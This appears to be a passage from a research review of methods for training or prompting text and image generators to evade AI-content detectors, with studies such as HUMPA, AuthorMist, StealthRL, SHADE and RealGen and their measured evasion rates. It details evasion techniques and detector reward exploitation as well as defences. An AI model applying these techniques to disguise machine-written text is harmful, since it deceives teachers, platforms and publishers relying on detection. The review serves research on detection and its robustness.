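| Originality | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Sapling | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Training a language model against the RoBERTa-large detector lowered Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, probably because Originality uses a model similar to RoBERTa-large. GPTZero and Sapling detected the generated text slightly better than before. The paper's introduction reports an average fall in AUROC of 0.15 across commercial detectors, but the individual results for the four detectors give an average fall of 0.075. Originality accounts for all of that fall because the changes in the other three cancel out.

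GPTZero and Winston performed close to chance before any training, so there was little detection to evade. Xu, Zhong and colleagues later found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) that GPTZero and another commercial detector, Pangram, usually classify text from base models as human. Llama-2-7B is a base model, meaning it was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, so the same weakness may explain the near-chance results on its text. The AUROC of 0.57 after training against GPTZero is also uncertain, because the paper that reports it elsewhere gives 0.16 for a model trained against GPTZero with the same perplexity.

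Among free detectors, training against one mostly helped text evade only detectors of the same family. Training against RoBERTa-large left DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's word probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.81. Training against a simpler probability-based detector left RoBERTa-large at 0.86, slightly above its starting point. Log rank, which also relies on word probabilities, was an exception. Training against it cut RoBERTa-large's AUROC to 0.58, lower than training against RoBERTa-large itself did.

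Nicks and colleagues argue that training against the detectors that are hardest to beat gives the most transferable evasion, because those detectors rely on features that any accurate detector would use. Winston was easy to beat, and training against it left the median AUROC at 0.78, while training against Originality, which was harder to beat, left it at 0.62. But the paper's plot of this relationship has only five points and omits DetectGPT as an outlier. DetectGPT was fairly easy to beat (its AUROC fell to 0.47), yet training against it gave the lowest median, 0.53.

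AUROC is also an ambiguous measure of difficulty, since it can stay high because a detector's scores give a generator little to learn from. Sapling kept the highest AUROC of the commercial detectors, at 0.74, but training against it barely changed the median.

A detector's accuracy before training may be a better guide. Among the five detectors in the table, a higher AUROC on the untrained model always goes with a lower median, from Originality (0.99 and 0.62) to Winston (0.53 and 0.78). This holds even if each median leaves out the detector used in training. The pattern is looser among the free detectors, where log rank started at only 0.75 but gave the second-best median. It does fit the theory that training against an accurate detector moves a generator towards human text.

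Kumarage, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?*, trained a short sequence of input vectors to steer the generator's writing without changing its weights. Training against a classifier that was more accurate than DetectGPT, and fine-tuned on each generator's output, evaded DetectGPT better than training against DetectGPT itself. Gu, Li and Hu (2026), in *MASH*, found that evasion learned from trained classifiers carried over to Binoculars, a detector based on word probabilities, but not the other way round.

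### Three later designs

Nicks and colleagues had to retrain the model that wrote the text, which takes a lot of compute for a large model and is impossible for someone who can't change its weights. Later methods leave that model unchanged. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humanizing the Machine*, used a small trained model to steer a large one, a method they call HUMPA. David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, trained a separate model to rewrite finished text and rewarded it for evading commercial detectors. Ranganath and Ramesh also trained a rewriter, StealthRL, but rewarded it for evading two detectors at once.

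| Study | Access to the text's source | Detectors used as rewards | How it measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicks and colleagues | Model weights | One at a time, free or commercial | Perplexity, GPT-4 and human judges |
| Wang and colleagues | Word probabilities at every step | Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector | Word overlap and similarity of meaning |
| David and Gervais | Finished text only | One at a time, four commercial and two free | Similarity of meaning and perplexity |
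| Ranganath and Ramesh | Finished text only | Two free detectors together | Similarity of meaning, logical consistency, perplexity and a language model's ratings |

### Steering a large model with a small one

HUMPA trains the small model on pairs that Fast-DetectGPT has ranked. For each word the large model generates, HUMPA compares the small model's probabilities before and after training and shifts the large model's probabilities in the same direction. A weight, α, controls the size of the shift. If training doubled the small model's probability for one word and halved it for another, the large model's odds of choosing the first over the second would rise fourfold with α at 1 and twofold with α at 0.5.

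Wang and colleagues prove that the result matches a large model trained directly with a KL weight of β/α instead of β. A larger α therefore has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. The proof assumes that the small model has reached the exact optimum of its training objective, which real training only approaches.

The table gives average AUROCs on web text, stories and medical answers, before and after steering. The detectors ran without information about which model had written the text.

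| Large model | Fast-DetectGPT (reward) | Binoculars (held out) | RoBERTa-large (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.00 to 0.74 | 1.00 to 0.79 | 0.89 to 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.99 to 0.77 | 1.00 to 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.56 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.88 to 0.26 | 0.94 to 0.31 | 0.70 to 0.62 |

The paper's abstract reports an average AUROC drop of 70.4 percent. This average covers the three kinds of text but only one detector and one model, Fast-DetectGPT on Mixtral, and it is the largest such drop in the comparison. On Llama-3-70B, the drops were 22 percent for Fast-DetectGPT and 14 percent for Binoculars. When Fast-DetectGPT could use Llama-3-70B's own probabilities, its AUROC fell only from 0.995 to 0.886.

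The evasion carried over between subjects. With a small model trained on physics abstracts, Binoculars' AUROC on Mixtral's humanities abstracts fell from 0.83 to 0.19. Training in English also helped the large models evade detection in German.

Preparing the HUMPA attack on Llama-3-70B took about 14 hours, compared with 51 for training that model directly, but generating each text then took 47 seconds instead of 28. The method also needs the large model's word probabilities, so someone who sees only a chatbot's finished replies cannot use it.

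Wang and colleagues limited the loss of quality to 0.03 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, and 0.02 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The original models scored only about 0.28 on ROUGE-1, so the first limit allows a loss of roughly a tenth. The main comparison includes no human judges or commercial detectors.

### Commercial detectors as rewards

David and Gervais trained six versions of AuthorMist, each with a reward from a different detector, and tested all six on 300 machine-written news summaries. The table compares how well each detector worked before training with how much evasion the training produced. The six detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.86 on the original summaries.

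| Detector used as the reward | Its AUROC before | Its AUROC after | Average of all six after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Winston | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Sapling | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| GPTZero | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Hello-SimpleAI | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Starting accuracy again separates the useful rewards from the poor ones. The four detectors that started at 0.95 or above led to averages of 0.61 or less, while the two weak ones led to 0.78 and 0.82. How hard a detector is to beat predicts less, since Sapling was far easier to beat than GPTZero but led to almost the same average.

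OpenAI's detector became more accurate after a model had trained against it. Other rewriters raised its AUROC even further, to as much as 0.99, so rewriting itself probably made the text easier for this detector to recognise, and training against the detector only limited this effect. The detector passed 95.67 percent of the trained model's texts as human, which is a high rate but lower than for the original summaries, all of which had passed.

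Originality shows a similar gap between the two measures. The model trained against this detector got 94 percent of its texts past the threshold, but the AUROC was still 0.80, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

AuthorMist's transfer results are hard to interpret because it writes several versions of each text and keeps the one with the lowest average detector score. If that average included the detectors used in the test, the texts were selected partly for their low scores on those same detectors. Ranganath and Ramesh later tested a released AuthorMist model with one rewrite per text and four free detectors. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detectors caught 20.3 percent of its texts on average, compared with 28.4 percent after ordinary paraphrasing and 45.0 percent with no rewriting.

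David and Gervais measured quality mainly by comparing embeddings of the original and rewritten texts. The median similarity was about 0.94 or higher for every version, but they found that rewriting occasionally changed the meaning, especially in technical writing. Changing a single number can make a sentence false but barely change its embedding.

### Several detectors at once

A generator trained to evade one detector may not evade others as well. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes SHADE, a system that evaded its training detector 98.5 percent of the time but placed sixth and seventh in a contest judged by detectors it had not trained against. Ranganath and Ramesh's StealthRL is rewarded for evading RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT, with a small bonus for preserving meaning. They held out two other detectors, Binoculars and a classifier from the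 MAGE benchmark, and tested on about 30,000 human and machine texts. The table's middle three columns show the share of machine texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Detector | No rewriting | Ordinary paraphrase | StealthRL | AUROC after StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (reward) | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0.691 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (reward) | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.089 |
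| Binoculars (held out) | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.055 |
| MAGE (held out) | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 0.891 |

Binoculars is a weak test of transfer here because it works much like Fast-DetectGPT, and the researchers ran it with two versions of GPT-2. It caught only 36.7 percent of the unaltered texts, compared with the 93.5 percent that Perrone and Romano measured on other texts. The MAGE classifier is a better test. It caught few StealthRL texts at the strict threshold, but it caught 27.2 percent at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and its AUROC of 0.891 shows that it could still usually distinguish them from human writing.

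Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scored StealthRL's texts as more human than almost all real human texts. Reversing Binoculars' scores would turn its AUROC of 0.055 into 0.945, so they still separate StealthRL's texts from human writing very well. The rewriter had overshot, making its texts less predictable to a language model than human writing is. Their perplexity under GPT-2 was 149, up from 27 for the original machine texts.

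The rewriting also damaged the text much more than ordinary paraphrasing did. A language model rated the quality of the rewrites at 2.51 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for ordinary paraphrases. Another model checked whether the original and the rewrite each implied the other, and the average score fell from 0.967 to 0.316. Embedding similarity, a common measure, fell only from 0.974 to 0.901, so it did not reflect most of the loss.

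The loss in quality may depend heavily on the training run. In an earlier check on 2,000 texts, a StealthRL model trained with the same balance of rewards scored 4.10 for quality, and three detectors caught only 5.0 percent of its texts. The check used a smaller sample and left out the MAGE classifier, but it suggests that a model can sometimes evade detectors well without writing as poorly as in the main test.

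### How much the reward contributes

Rewriting lowers detection even when no detector guides it, so a fair test needs a comparison with a rewriter trained without the detector's reward. David and Gervais trained one on the same data, and it lowered the average AUROC from 0.86 to 0.68. Their best model, trained against Originality, lowered it to 0.49, so about half of the total drop came without a detector's reward. The reward mattered much more at Originality's own threshold, where it raised the share of texts that passed from 18 to 94 percent.

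In a small preliminary test, StealthRL's evasion rate was 64.1 percent when the reward measured only how well meaning was preserved, and 77.4 percent when it also included the detectors' scores. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) found a smaller effect in a system that rewrites Chinese text, where evasion was 94.6 percent with a detector reward and 92.4 percent without it. The detector reward improved quality more than evasion, lowering perplexity and keeping the text closer to the original meaning.

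These comparisons involve rewriters, whose training data or task already changes a text's style. In Nicks and colleagues' experiments, only the detector's ranking distinguishes the preferred texts from the rejected ones, so the reward is a more likely cause of the evasion.

However, that method did poorly in a later test. Gu and colleagues tried it against RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned for particular kinds of writing, and at most 31 percent of its texts passed. At most 8 percent passed Binoculars. The test was not an exact replication, because Gu and colleagues treated the method as a way to paraphrase text, whereas Nicks and colleagues trained the model that writes it. Nicks and colleagues also mainly measured AUROC, while Gu and colleagues mainly measured the share of texts that pass a threshold.

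Gu and colleagues' rewriter, MASH, evaded five detectors, including two commercial ones, 92 percent of the time on average. MASH also trains on pairs of texts, but a person wrote the preferred text in each pair, and the detector helps select the rejected one. The researchers then retrained detectors on MASH's output, which cut its success rate to nearly zero, so much of the evasion had depended on the detectors staying unchanged. However, the retrained detectors lost an average of 18.7 percent in accuracy on ordinary texts, a serious drawback for a school or publisher that mostly checks writing nobody has tried to disguise.

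## Whether text that evades detectors is more human

One way to test whether evasive text has become more human or only exploits the detector's blind spots is to retrain a detector on it, as Gu and colleagues did. Another is to score the text with a detector that relies on different features from the one that supplied the reward, since more human text should be harder for both to recognise as machine-written.

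### A detector of writing style

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) ran this test with StyleDetect, a detector that uses a style representation. This is a neural network that gives two texts similar embeddings when they have the same author, rather than when they have similar meanings. Researchers train it on documents with known authors, moving the embeddings of each author's documents closer together and further from those of other authors. Although these authors are people, the embeddings also differ from one language model to another. StyleDetect scores a new text by how close its embedding is to those of some examples of machine writing.

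Rivera Soto and colleagues trained three open chat models with Nicks and colleagues' method, in which a detector picks the more human-looking of two texts. They did this once with Fast-DetectGPT as the detector and once with StyleDetect. The table gives average AUROCs on Reddit comments.

| Detector used as the reward | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
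| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT sharply lowered its AUROC and that of Binoculars, a similar detector, but StyleDetect's AUROC hardly changed. The two large drops are also less impressive than they look, because reversing Fast-DetectGPT's scores would turn its AUROC of 0.35 back into 0.65. So on average, the trained models' texts were no harder to separate from human ones than before.

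StyleDetect had a large advantage in this comparison because Rivera Soto and colleagues gave it 100 texts from the original version of each model, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars got no examples. The researchers did this deliberately to test whether training erased the original model's style, but a teacher or moderator may not know which model to collect examples from. To check whether the examples alone explained the result, the researchers built SemDetect, which uses the same 100 texts but compares meaning instead of style. Its AUROC never exceeded 0.67 in this experiment. They also report that StyleDetect remained robust when its examples came from other language models, which makes the advantage less of a concern.

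StyleDetect's AUROC stayed at 0.96 even when StyleDetect was the training reward. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that there is no single human style, so rewarding a model for looking less like a machine does not give it a particular style to adopt. The training method may also be part of the reason, because both texts in each training pair come from the same model. If that model never writes in a human style, neither text offers an example to learn from. The result shows that this kind of training made little use of StyleDetect's scores, but it does not show that a machine cannot imitate style. The researchers later built a rewriter that evaded every detector they tested, including StyleDetect, when the detectors judged single texts. Detection recovered as the detectors received more texts from the same source.

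Existing rewriting tools tended to remove one sign of machine writing and add another, as RADAR's paraphraser had. TinyStyler, which imitates a chosen author, lowered StyleDetect's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87, the largest drop in the comparison. But it raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92.

### Judging several texts together

Rivera Soto and colleagues judged several texts from one source together by averaging each detector's scores. Five texts were enough to identify a generator trained against Fast-DetectGPT, even at false-positive rates of 1 percent or less. This fits Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem that differences between two sources become easier to detect as the number of texts grows.

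Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that an evader cannot always choose how much text to reveal, because many institutions already hold several texts by the same person. Universities keep students' earlier essays, conference organisers can compare all the reviews that one reviewer submits, and online platforms store their users' posts. The researchers argue that universities in particular should judge several texts together, because a false accusation can seriously harm a student.

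Averaging works best when the same source wrote all the texts. A student who uses a language model for one essay in five shifts the average about a fifth as much as one who uses it for every essay. Since the number of texts needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, detecting the occasional user takes about 25 times as many essays. Averaging also doesn't protect a student whose natural style resembles a machine's, since all of that student's texts may score high. Comparing the essays with the student's own earlier writing would be fairer, but only if the university knows that the student wrote it unaided.

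### The Voight-Kampff contest

The yearly Voight-Kampff contest offers a broader test, because the people trying to evade detection do not know which detectors will judge their texts. PAN and ELOQUENT, two groups that organise research competitions, have run it together since 2024. PAN teams submit detectors, and ELOQUENT teams submit machine-written texts designed to pass as human, according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026).

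In the first year, the detectors had to pick the human text from each pair, which proved easy. From 2025, they judged one text at a time. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's contest. The organisers chose 22 human texts, including parts of the Book of Esther and the Maastricht Treaty, and had ChatGPT summarise them. The ELOQUENT teams received only the summaries and had language models write new texts from them. The table gives the detectors' average error rate on some of the entries, with a small adjustment for cases they left undecided.

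| Text | Error rate |
|---|---|
| PJS-team, translated and translated back | 0.626 |
| HumanAIzers, translated and translated back | 0.618 |
| JUNLP_SS, written by GPT-2 | 0.477 |
| HumanAIzers, letters swapped for similar-looking characters | 0.436 |
| HumanAIzers, written in the voice of a persona | 0.083 |
| The original human texts | 0.136 |

These results suggest that evasion is a poor measure of human-like writing. GPT-2, from 2019, writes much worse than the models behind the other entries, yet its texts evaded the detectors far more often than those of a newer model writing as a persona. The detectors may have done badly on GPT-2's texts because the contest's training data came mostly from much newer models. Swapping letters for similar-looking characters to evade detectors doesn't change the writing at all.

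The detectors also misclassified some human texts, and almost all of these errors came from two of the 22, the extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that producing "truly human-like text remains an open challenge".

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, note that the two most successful teams relied on prompting and translation without any fine-tuning, so neither trained a model against a detector.

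The winning detector, mdok, had an average score of 0.989 across several measures, compared with 0.929 for the runner-up. In *mdok of KInIT*, Macko (2025) describes making it by fine-tuning a language model with 14 billion parameters. He replaced letters with similar-looking characters in a small share of the training texts so that the detector would learn to handle such substitutions. He chose the final version by its results on 2,000 texts from 18 other datasets, where its AUROC was only 0.70, compared with 0.997 on the contest's own validation texts. In the contest, mdok missed 42 percent of texts rewritten by the paraphraser DIPPER, though the rewriting badly damaged many of them.

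### Training against last year's winner

Macko published mdok's source code, and Tommasel and Rodriguez used his method to build the reward for SHADE, their entry in the 2026 contest. The original 14-billion-parameter model didn't fit in their graphics cards' memory, so they trained a much smaller RoBERTa model on the 2025 contest data as a stand-in. The smaller model reached an F1 score of 99 percent on the contest's validation texts.

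They then used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, rewarding it when the surrogate gave its text a low machine-written score. The trained model gets up to ten tries at each contest text. SHADE submits the first version that scores low enough, or the lowest-scoring one if none does. Under this procedure, texts that passed the surrogate rose from 1 in 66 (1.5 percent) before training to 65 in 66 (98.5 percent) after it. With only one try each, 39 of the 66 passed (59.1 percent), so much of the final result came from using the surrogate to select texts as well as to reward the model.

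The texts themselves also changed.

| Average per text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 551 | 374 |
| Number of different words, divided by total words | 0.478 | 0.414 |
| Proportion of words used only once | 0.339 | 0.258 |
| Repetition of two-word sequences | 0.138 | 0.223 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 41.9 | 52.7 |

Shorter texts normally have a higher proportion of different words because they have less room for repetition. Here the proportion fell even though the texts became much shorter, so the loss of variety is probably larger than it looks. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model found patterns that exploit the surrogate. The comparison has no figures for human texts, so it cannot show directly whether the writing became more or less like them. But the trained model also repeated itself more, which does not look like an improvement.

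SHADE placed sixth and seventh against the contest's unfamiliar detectors, with scores of 0.320 and 0.338, where lower is better. The first-placed entry scored 0.144 and the tenth scored 0.926. Some of SHADE's evasion seems to have carried over to the new detectors, but it is unclear how much the training contributed because the untrained Llama model was not among the ten best entries.

### How the 2026 winners evaded detection

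Galat and Rizoiu, of the University of Technology Sydney, took the first five places without training a generator. They prompted existing models, mainly Claude Opus 4.7, to write kinds of prose that were rare in the detectors' training data. They used detectors only to choose among finished texts. For their best entry, they scored the candidates for each topic with eight detectors and judge models and favoured the text whose worst score was least suspicious. Searching through many outputs this way can exploit a detector's mistakes, as training can, but it leaves the model unchanged.

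Their experiments suggest that the texts passed because they were unfamiliar, not because they were more human. In one test, language models estimated how likely each text was to be written by a human. Ordinary Claude text averaged 0.54, while text produced with PJS-team's 2025 method averaged only 0.30. One of the new kinds of prose scored 0.535, almost the same as ordinary Claude text, yet it passed a detector retrained on the 2025 evasions 79.8 percent of the time. Each average comes from 40 judgements, and human readers might have judged the texts differently.

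Galat and Rizoiu also tried the opposite approach, showing Claude human passages from the detectors' own training data and asking it to match the voice, vocabulary and imperfections. They expected this to work very well, but the resulting texts evaded one retrained detector 0.6 percent of the time and another not at all. This was much less effective than writing text unlike any of the detectors' examples.

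Detectors trained on different data also missed different kinds of text. One kind of prose evaded a retrained detector 84.6 percent of the time, but evaded three detectors trained only on the 2025 contest data 19 percent of the time on average. Only one kind did well against both, evading the retrained detector 65 percent of the time and the other three at least 97 percent of the time, and it made up most of the winning entry. When two language models judged these texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly all of them as human, but GPT-5.4 accepted only about half.

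### Whether detectors learned from earlier evasions

Retraining detectors was enough to defeat the method that won the 2025 contest. Galat and Rizoiu applied the winning PJS-team's method to text from four language models. A RoBERTa detector trained on the 2025 contest data had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.9994 on ordinary validation texts, but the method fooled it between 57 and 99 percent of the time, depending on which language model wrote the text. They then trained new detectors on a mixture of ordinary and disguised machine text, and the method's success rate fell to 2.5 percent or less. Retraining could not have achieved this if the method had made the text statistically close to human writing.

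However, the retrained detectors had a serious weakness with undisguised machine text. The differences that Galat and Rizoiu report imply that the detectors missed between 51 and 77 percent of it, and they caught text more easily when PJS-team's method had altered it.

Galat and Rizoiu's own method was harder to stop. They added about 1,000 human-written passages in one of their unusual styles to a detector's training data and predicted that the method's success rate would fall from 79.8 percent to 20 percent or less. It rose to 84.6 percent. But they added no machine imitations of that style, so the detector may have learned to associate it with people. A GAN's discriminator would have trained on the imitations too, so this result doesn't show that the method would still evade a fully retrained detector.

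There is less evidence about what the contest's real detectors learned from one year to the next. Macko had trained mdok on a known trick, and of the disguises the PAN organisers themselves applied to machine text in 2025, only DIPPER's rewriting affected it. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a detector built from features that should work across many kinds of writing and don't depend on a particular language model. It scored 0.979 on the 2025 test texts but only 0.891 on the 2026 ones, and placed seventh. The new evasion methods may have contributed to the drop, but the 2026 contest also had language models imitate specific human authors, and PAN had warned teams to expect unfamiliar models and disguises.

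## Image, video and speech detectors as targets and as teachers

Someone with a fake image can get past a detector in two ways. They can alter the finished image until the detector misjudges it, which doesn't make the image more realistic. Or they can train the image generator on the detector's score, so that its later images may have fewer of the flaws the detector responds to, which can make them more convincing to people.

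### Altering a finished fake

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, altered finished images to fool a detector whose AUROC was 0.95. With full access to the detector, they worked out how each pixel affected its score and adjusted the pixels to change it. Changing only the lowest bit of each pixel cut the AUROC to 0.0005, which means the detector ranked almost every altered fake as more real than almost every photograph. A version of the attack that needed no access to the detector still cut the AUROC to 0.22.

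The attacks did not visibly change the images, so any flaw, such as a sixth finger, remained. These results are therefore not evidence about realism. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) describes similar attacks on anti-spoofing systems, which check whether a voice recording is genuine. Listeners could not tell the altered recordings from unaltered ones.

Current image detectors often fail on ordinary fakes too. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. The table gives results for three published detectors (OmniAID, Effort and UniGenDet) and the best general-purpose model in the test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on fakes and on photographs, so guessing gives 50 percent.

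| Detector | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 30.8% | 5.8% | 62.5% |
| Effort | 28.0% | 20.7% | 53.7% |
| UniGenDet | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| Average of ten image detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

Each of the ten image detectors did worse on these images than it did on average across eight older collections. For 37 percent of the AI images, at least three quarters of the systems tested classified the image as real. The collection includes only fakes that someone had documented, so it cannot measure how well detectors do on fakes that nobody has exposed.

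General-purpose models did better partly because they drew on knowledge of events. Kimi-K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing irregular letters and flames but also that the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge helps a fact-checker but makes the training reward confusing, because a generator could raise its score by avoiding events covered by the judge's knowledge, without drawing flames any better.

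### RealGen

In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used detectors to train an image generator because they wanted to remove the smooth skin and oily shine that give away many generated photographs. They first fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image over many small steps, and then trained it with GRPO.

Each image received three scores. Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model tuned for detection, looked for visible flaws such as greasy skin and malformed hands. OmniAID looked for traces that people cannot see, such as abnormal noise patterns. A third model, Long-CLIP, measured how well the image matched the prompt, so that the generator could not gain realism by ignoring the request. The combined reward for image i was

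A(i) = Σₖ (rₖ(i) − mₖ) / sₖ

where rₖ(i) is the image's score on measure k, and mₖ and sₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that score across the batch. The division by sₖ means that only relative differences count. Suppose OmniAID gives four images "real" scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. The fourth image then contributes about 1.7 to its combined reward, exactly as it would if the scores were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A detector can therefore guide a generator even while it confidently classifies every image as fake.

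GRPO needs random variation between the images it compares, but too much makes a diffusion model's images noisy and blurry. Most detectors were not trained on such images and tend to misjudge them. Ye and colleagues therefore confined the randomness to a few consecutive steps and gave the detectors only fully generated images.

Ye and colleagues tested the trained generator on captions from 1,000 real photographs. GPT-5 and Effort, a detector that had not supplied any reward, scored how real the images looked. GPT-5 also compared each generated image with a real photograph and chose the more realistic one, so a 50 percent win rate would mean it could not tell them apart. For comparison, the researchers trained the same generator with rewards from PickScore and HPSv2.1, two models of human preference. The images matched their prompts about equally well under every reward.

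| Reward | Wins against real photographs | GPT-5's "real" score | Effort's "real" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 43.4% | 92.8 | 31.71 |
| PickScore | 23.0% | 45.2 | 12.75 |
| HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | 39.0 | 11.46 |
| None (original generator) | 12.6% | 43.0 | 14.85 |

Rewards from the detectors improved realism much more than rewards from the preference models. Ye and colleagues argue that people often prefer attractive images to realistic ones, so a candid snapshot can score poorly, and that PickScore favours purple tones and HPSv2 red ones. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports their argument, finding that widely used rewards for beauty, human preference and prompt matching all fail to penalise structural flaws, and that adding a reward for avoiding them made images more realistic.

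Even so, training on PickScore raised the win rate against real photographs by about 10 points, a third of the gain from training on the detectors, so some of the improvement does not depend on detection. The initial fine-tuning may also account for some of the improvement, but the comparison does not include a generator that had only that fine-tuning.

The rise in Effort's score shows that the evasion carried over to another detector, but it is weak evidence that the images became more realistic. Effort gave images from GPT-Image-1, then a leading commercial model, a "real" score of 5.7, and images from the much older SDXL a score of 8.4. Yet GPT-Image-1 won 34 percent of its comparisons with real photographs and SDXL only 9 percent. Across the 13 other generators that Ye and colleagues tested, the correlation between Effort's score and the win rate against real photographs is only about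 0.12. For OmniAID and Forensic-Chat, the two detectors used as rewards, it is about 0.7. These two therefore seem to measure something close to realism as judged by GPT-5, which makes them plausible teachers, while Effort mostly measures something else.

Effort is also less independent than "held-out" might suggest. Ye and colleagues call it unrelated, but Effort's first author, Zhiyuan Yan, also co-wrote *RealGen*, and OmniAID and Forensic-Chat share authors with *RealGen* as well. This overlap doesn't invalidate the scores, but detectors from overlapping teams may have similar training data and blind spots.

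RealGen did not fool its own reward detectors. Its images' average score on OmniAID rose from 21.32 to 37.85, so the detector still rated them as more likely fake than real. SRPO, a model trained on human preferences, scored higher on OmniAID, at 40.09, and won 40.70 percent of its comparisons with real photographs. A language model trained on the same rewards to expand short prompts raised RealGen's OmniAID score to 47.20 and its win rate to 50.15 percent. The language model had learned to add scenic detail and natural-looking imperfections.

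The modest OmniAID score is mild evidence against reward exploitation, which in text often drove a detector's score far past that of human writing. However, RealGen trained for only about 230 steps, and the main results don't include the detectors' scores for real photographs, which would show how far RealGen's scores were from them.

The main judges were also models. GPT-5 and Forensic-Chat check much the same places for visible flaws, so a generator trained to score well with one may score well with the other without fooling people equally often. OmniAID and Forensic-Chat acted as discriminators in the weak sense, since training against them also improved the generator's results against a detector it had not trained on. But Ye and colleagues kept every detector fixed, so their results cannot show how quickly a detector retrained on RealGen's images would learn to recognise them.

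### Detectors in released image models

Large companies have used detectors to train image models that anyone can download. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes using detection at two stages. Even a small share of machine-made images in the training data gave the model's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, so the team built a detector to remove machine-made images from the data. Later, during reinforcement learning, the team used an AI-image detector as a reward, alongside measures of distortion, human preference and correctly drawn text.

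Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) describes a reward model that scores images on instruction following, beauty and "AI-Content Detection perception". The fast version of Z-Image ranked first among open models and eighth overall in a public contest where people compare pairs of images.

Neither report measures how much the detection reward contributed, so the quality of these models is only weak evidence that the reward helps. Meituan also built its own detectors. A company with enough real photographs and a generator to produce fakes can do the same, so withholding public detectors would not stop it.

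A detector can also help train a generator through its internal features instead of its score. In *UniGenDet*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a single system to generate images and to detect generated ones. They then froze the detector and gave the generator noisy versions of real photographs, adding a loss that pushed the generator's internal features towards those the detector computed from the clean photographs. This loss was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.

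This design avoids one kind of reward exploitation. The target always comes from a real photograph, so the generator gains nothing by finding a strange image that the detector wrongly accepts. But the design requires the detector's weights, whereas RealGen's method needs only the detector's score.

The generator's FID, the statistical distance of its images from real ones, fell from 22.9 to 19.4 after joint training on generation and detection, and to 17.5 after guidance from the detector. Extra training alone may explain some of that improvement, because the generator trained on pictures from LAION, a large web collection, and the test compared its output with other LAION pictures. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a generator given the same extra training without the detector's features. They also measured image quality rather than evasion.

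### Training the detector on the new fakes

Other researchers use a detector to improve a generator's fakes and then use the fakes to improve the detector. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images that a detector mistook for photographs, then retrained the detector on those images. They also tried altering finished images instead. The table shows how accurately the detector, a standard network called ResNet-50, judged images from five test collections after each kind of extra training.

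| Extra images for the detector | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.5% |
| The same images with altered pixels | 70.6% |
| Images altered during generation | 70.2% |
| Images from the detector-guided generator | 76.0% |

Training the detector on images with altered pixels helped, but images from the retrained generator helped more, including on fakes from generators it had not seen. This suggests that a guided generator exposes weaknesses that are not specific to one attack.

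Fooling the detector did not necessarily make the generator's images more realistic. Cao and colleagues had to penalise the generator for drifting from its original images, and without that penalty the images looked worse and matched their prompts less well. Detector feedback did improve realism in RealGen, but Cao and colleagues used a simpler detector.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three different detectors as guides, and the resulting images largely overlapped in ResNet-50's feature space. Such shared weaknesses could explain why images that evade one detector also evade others.

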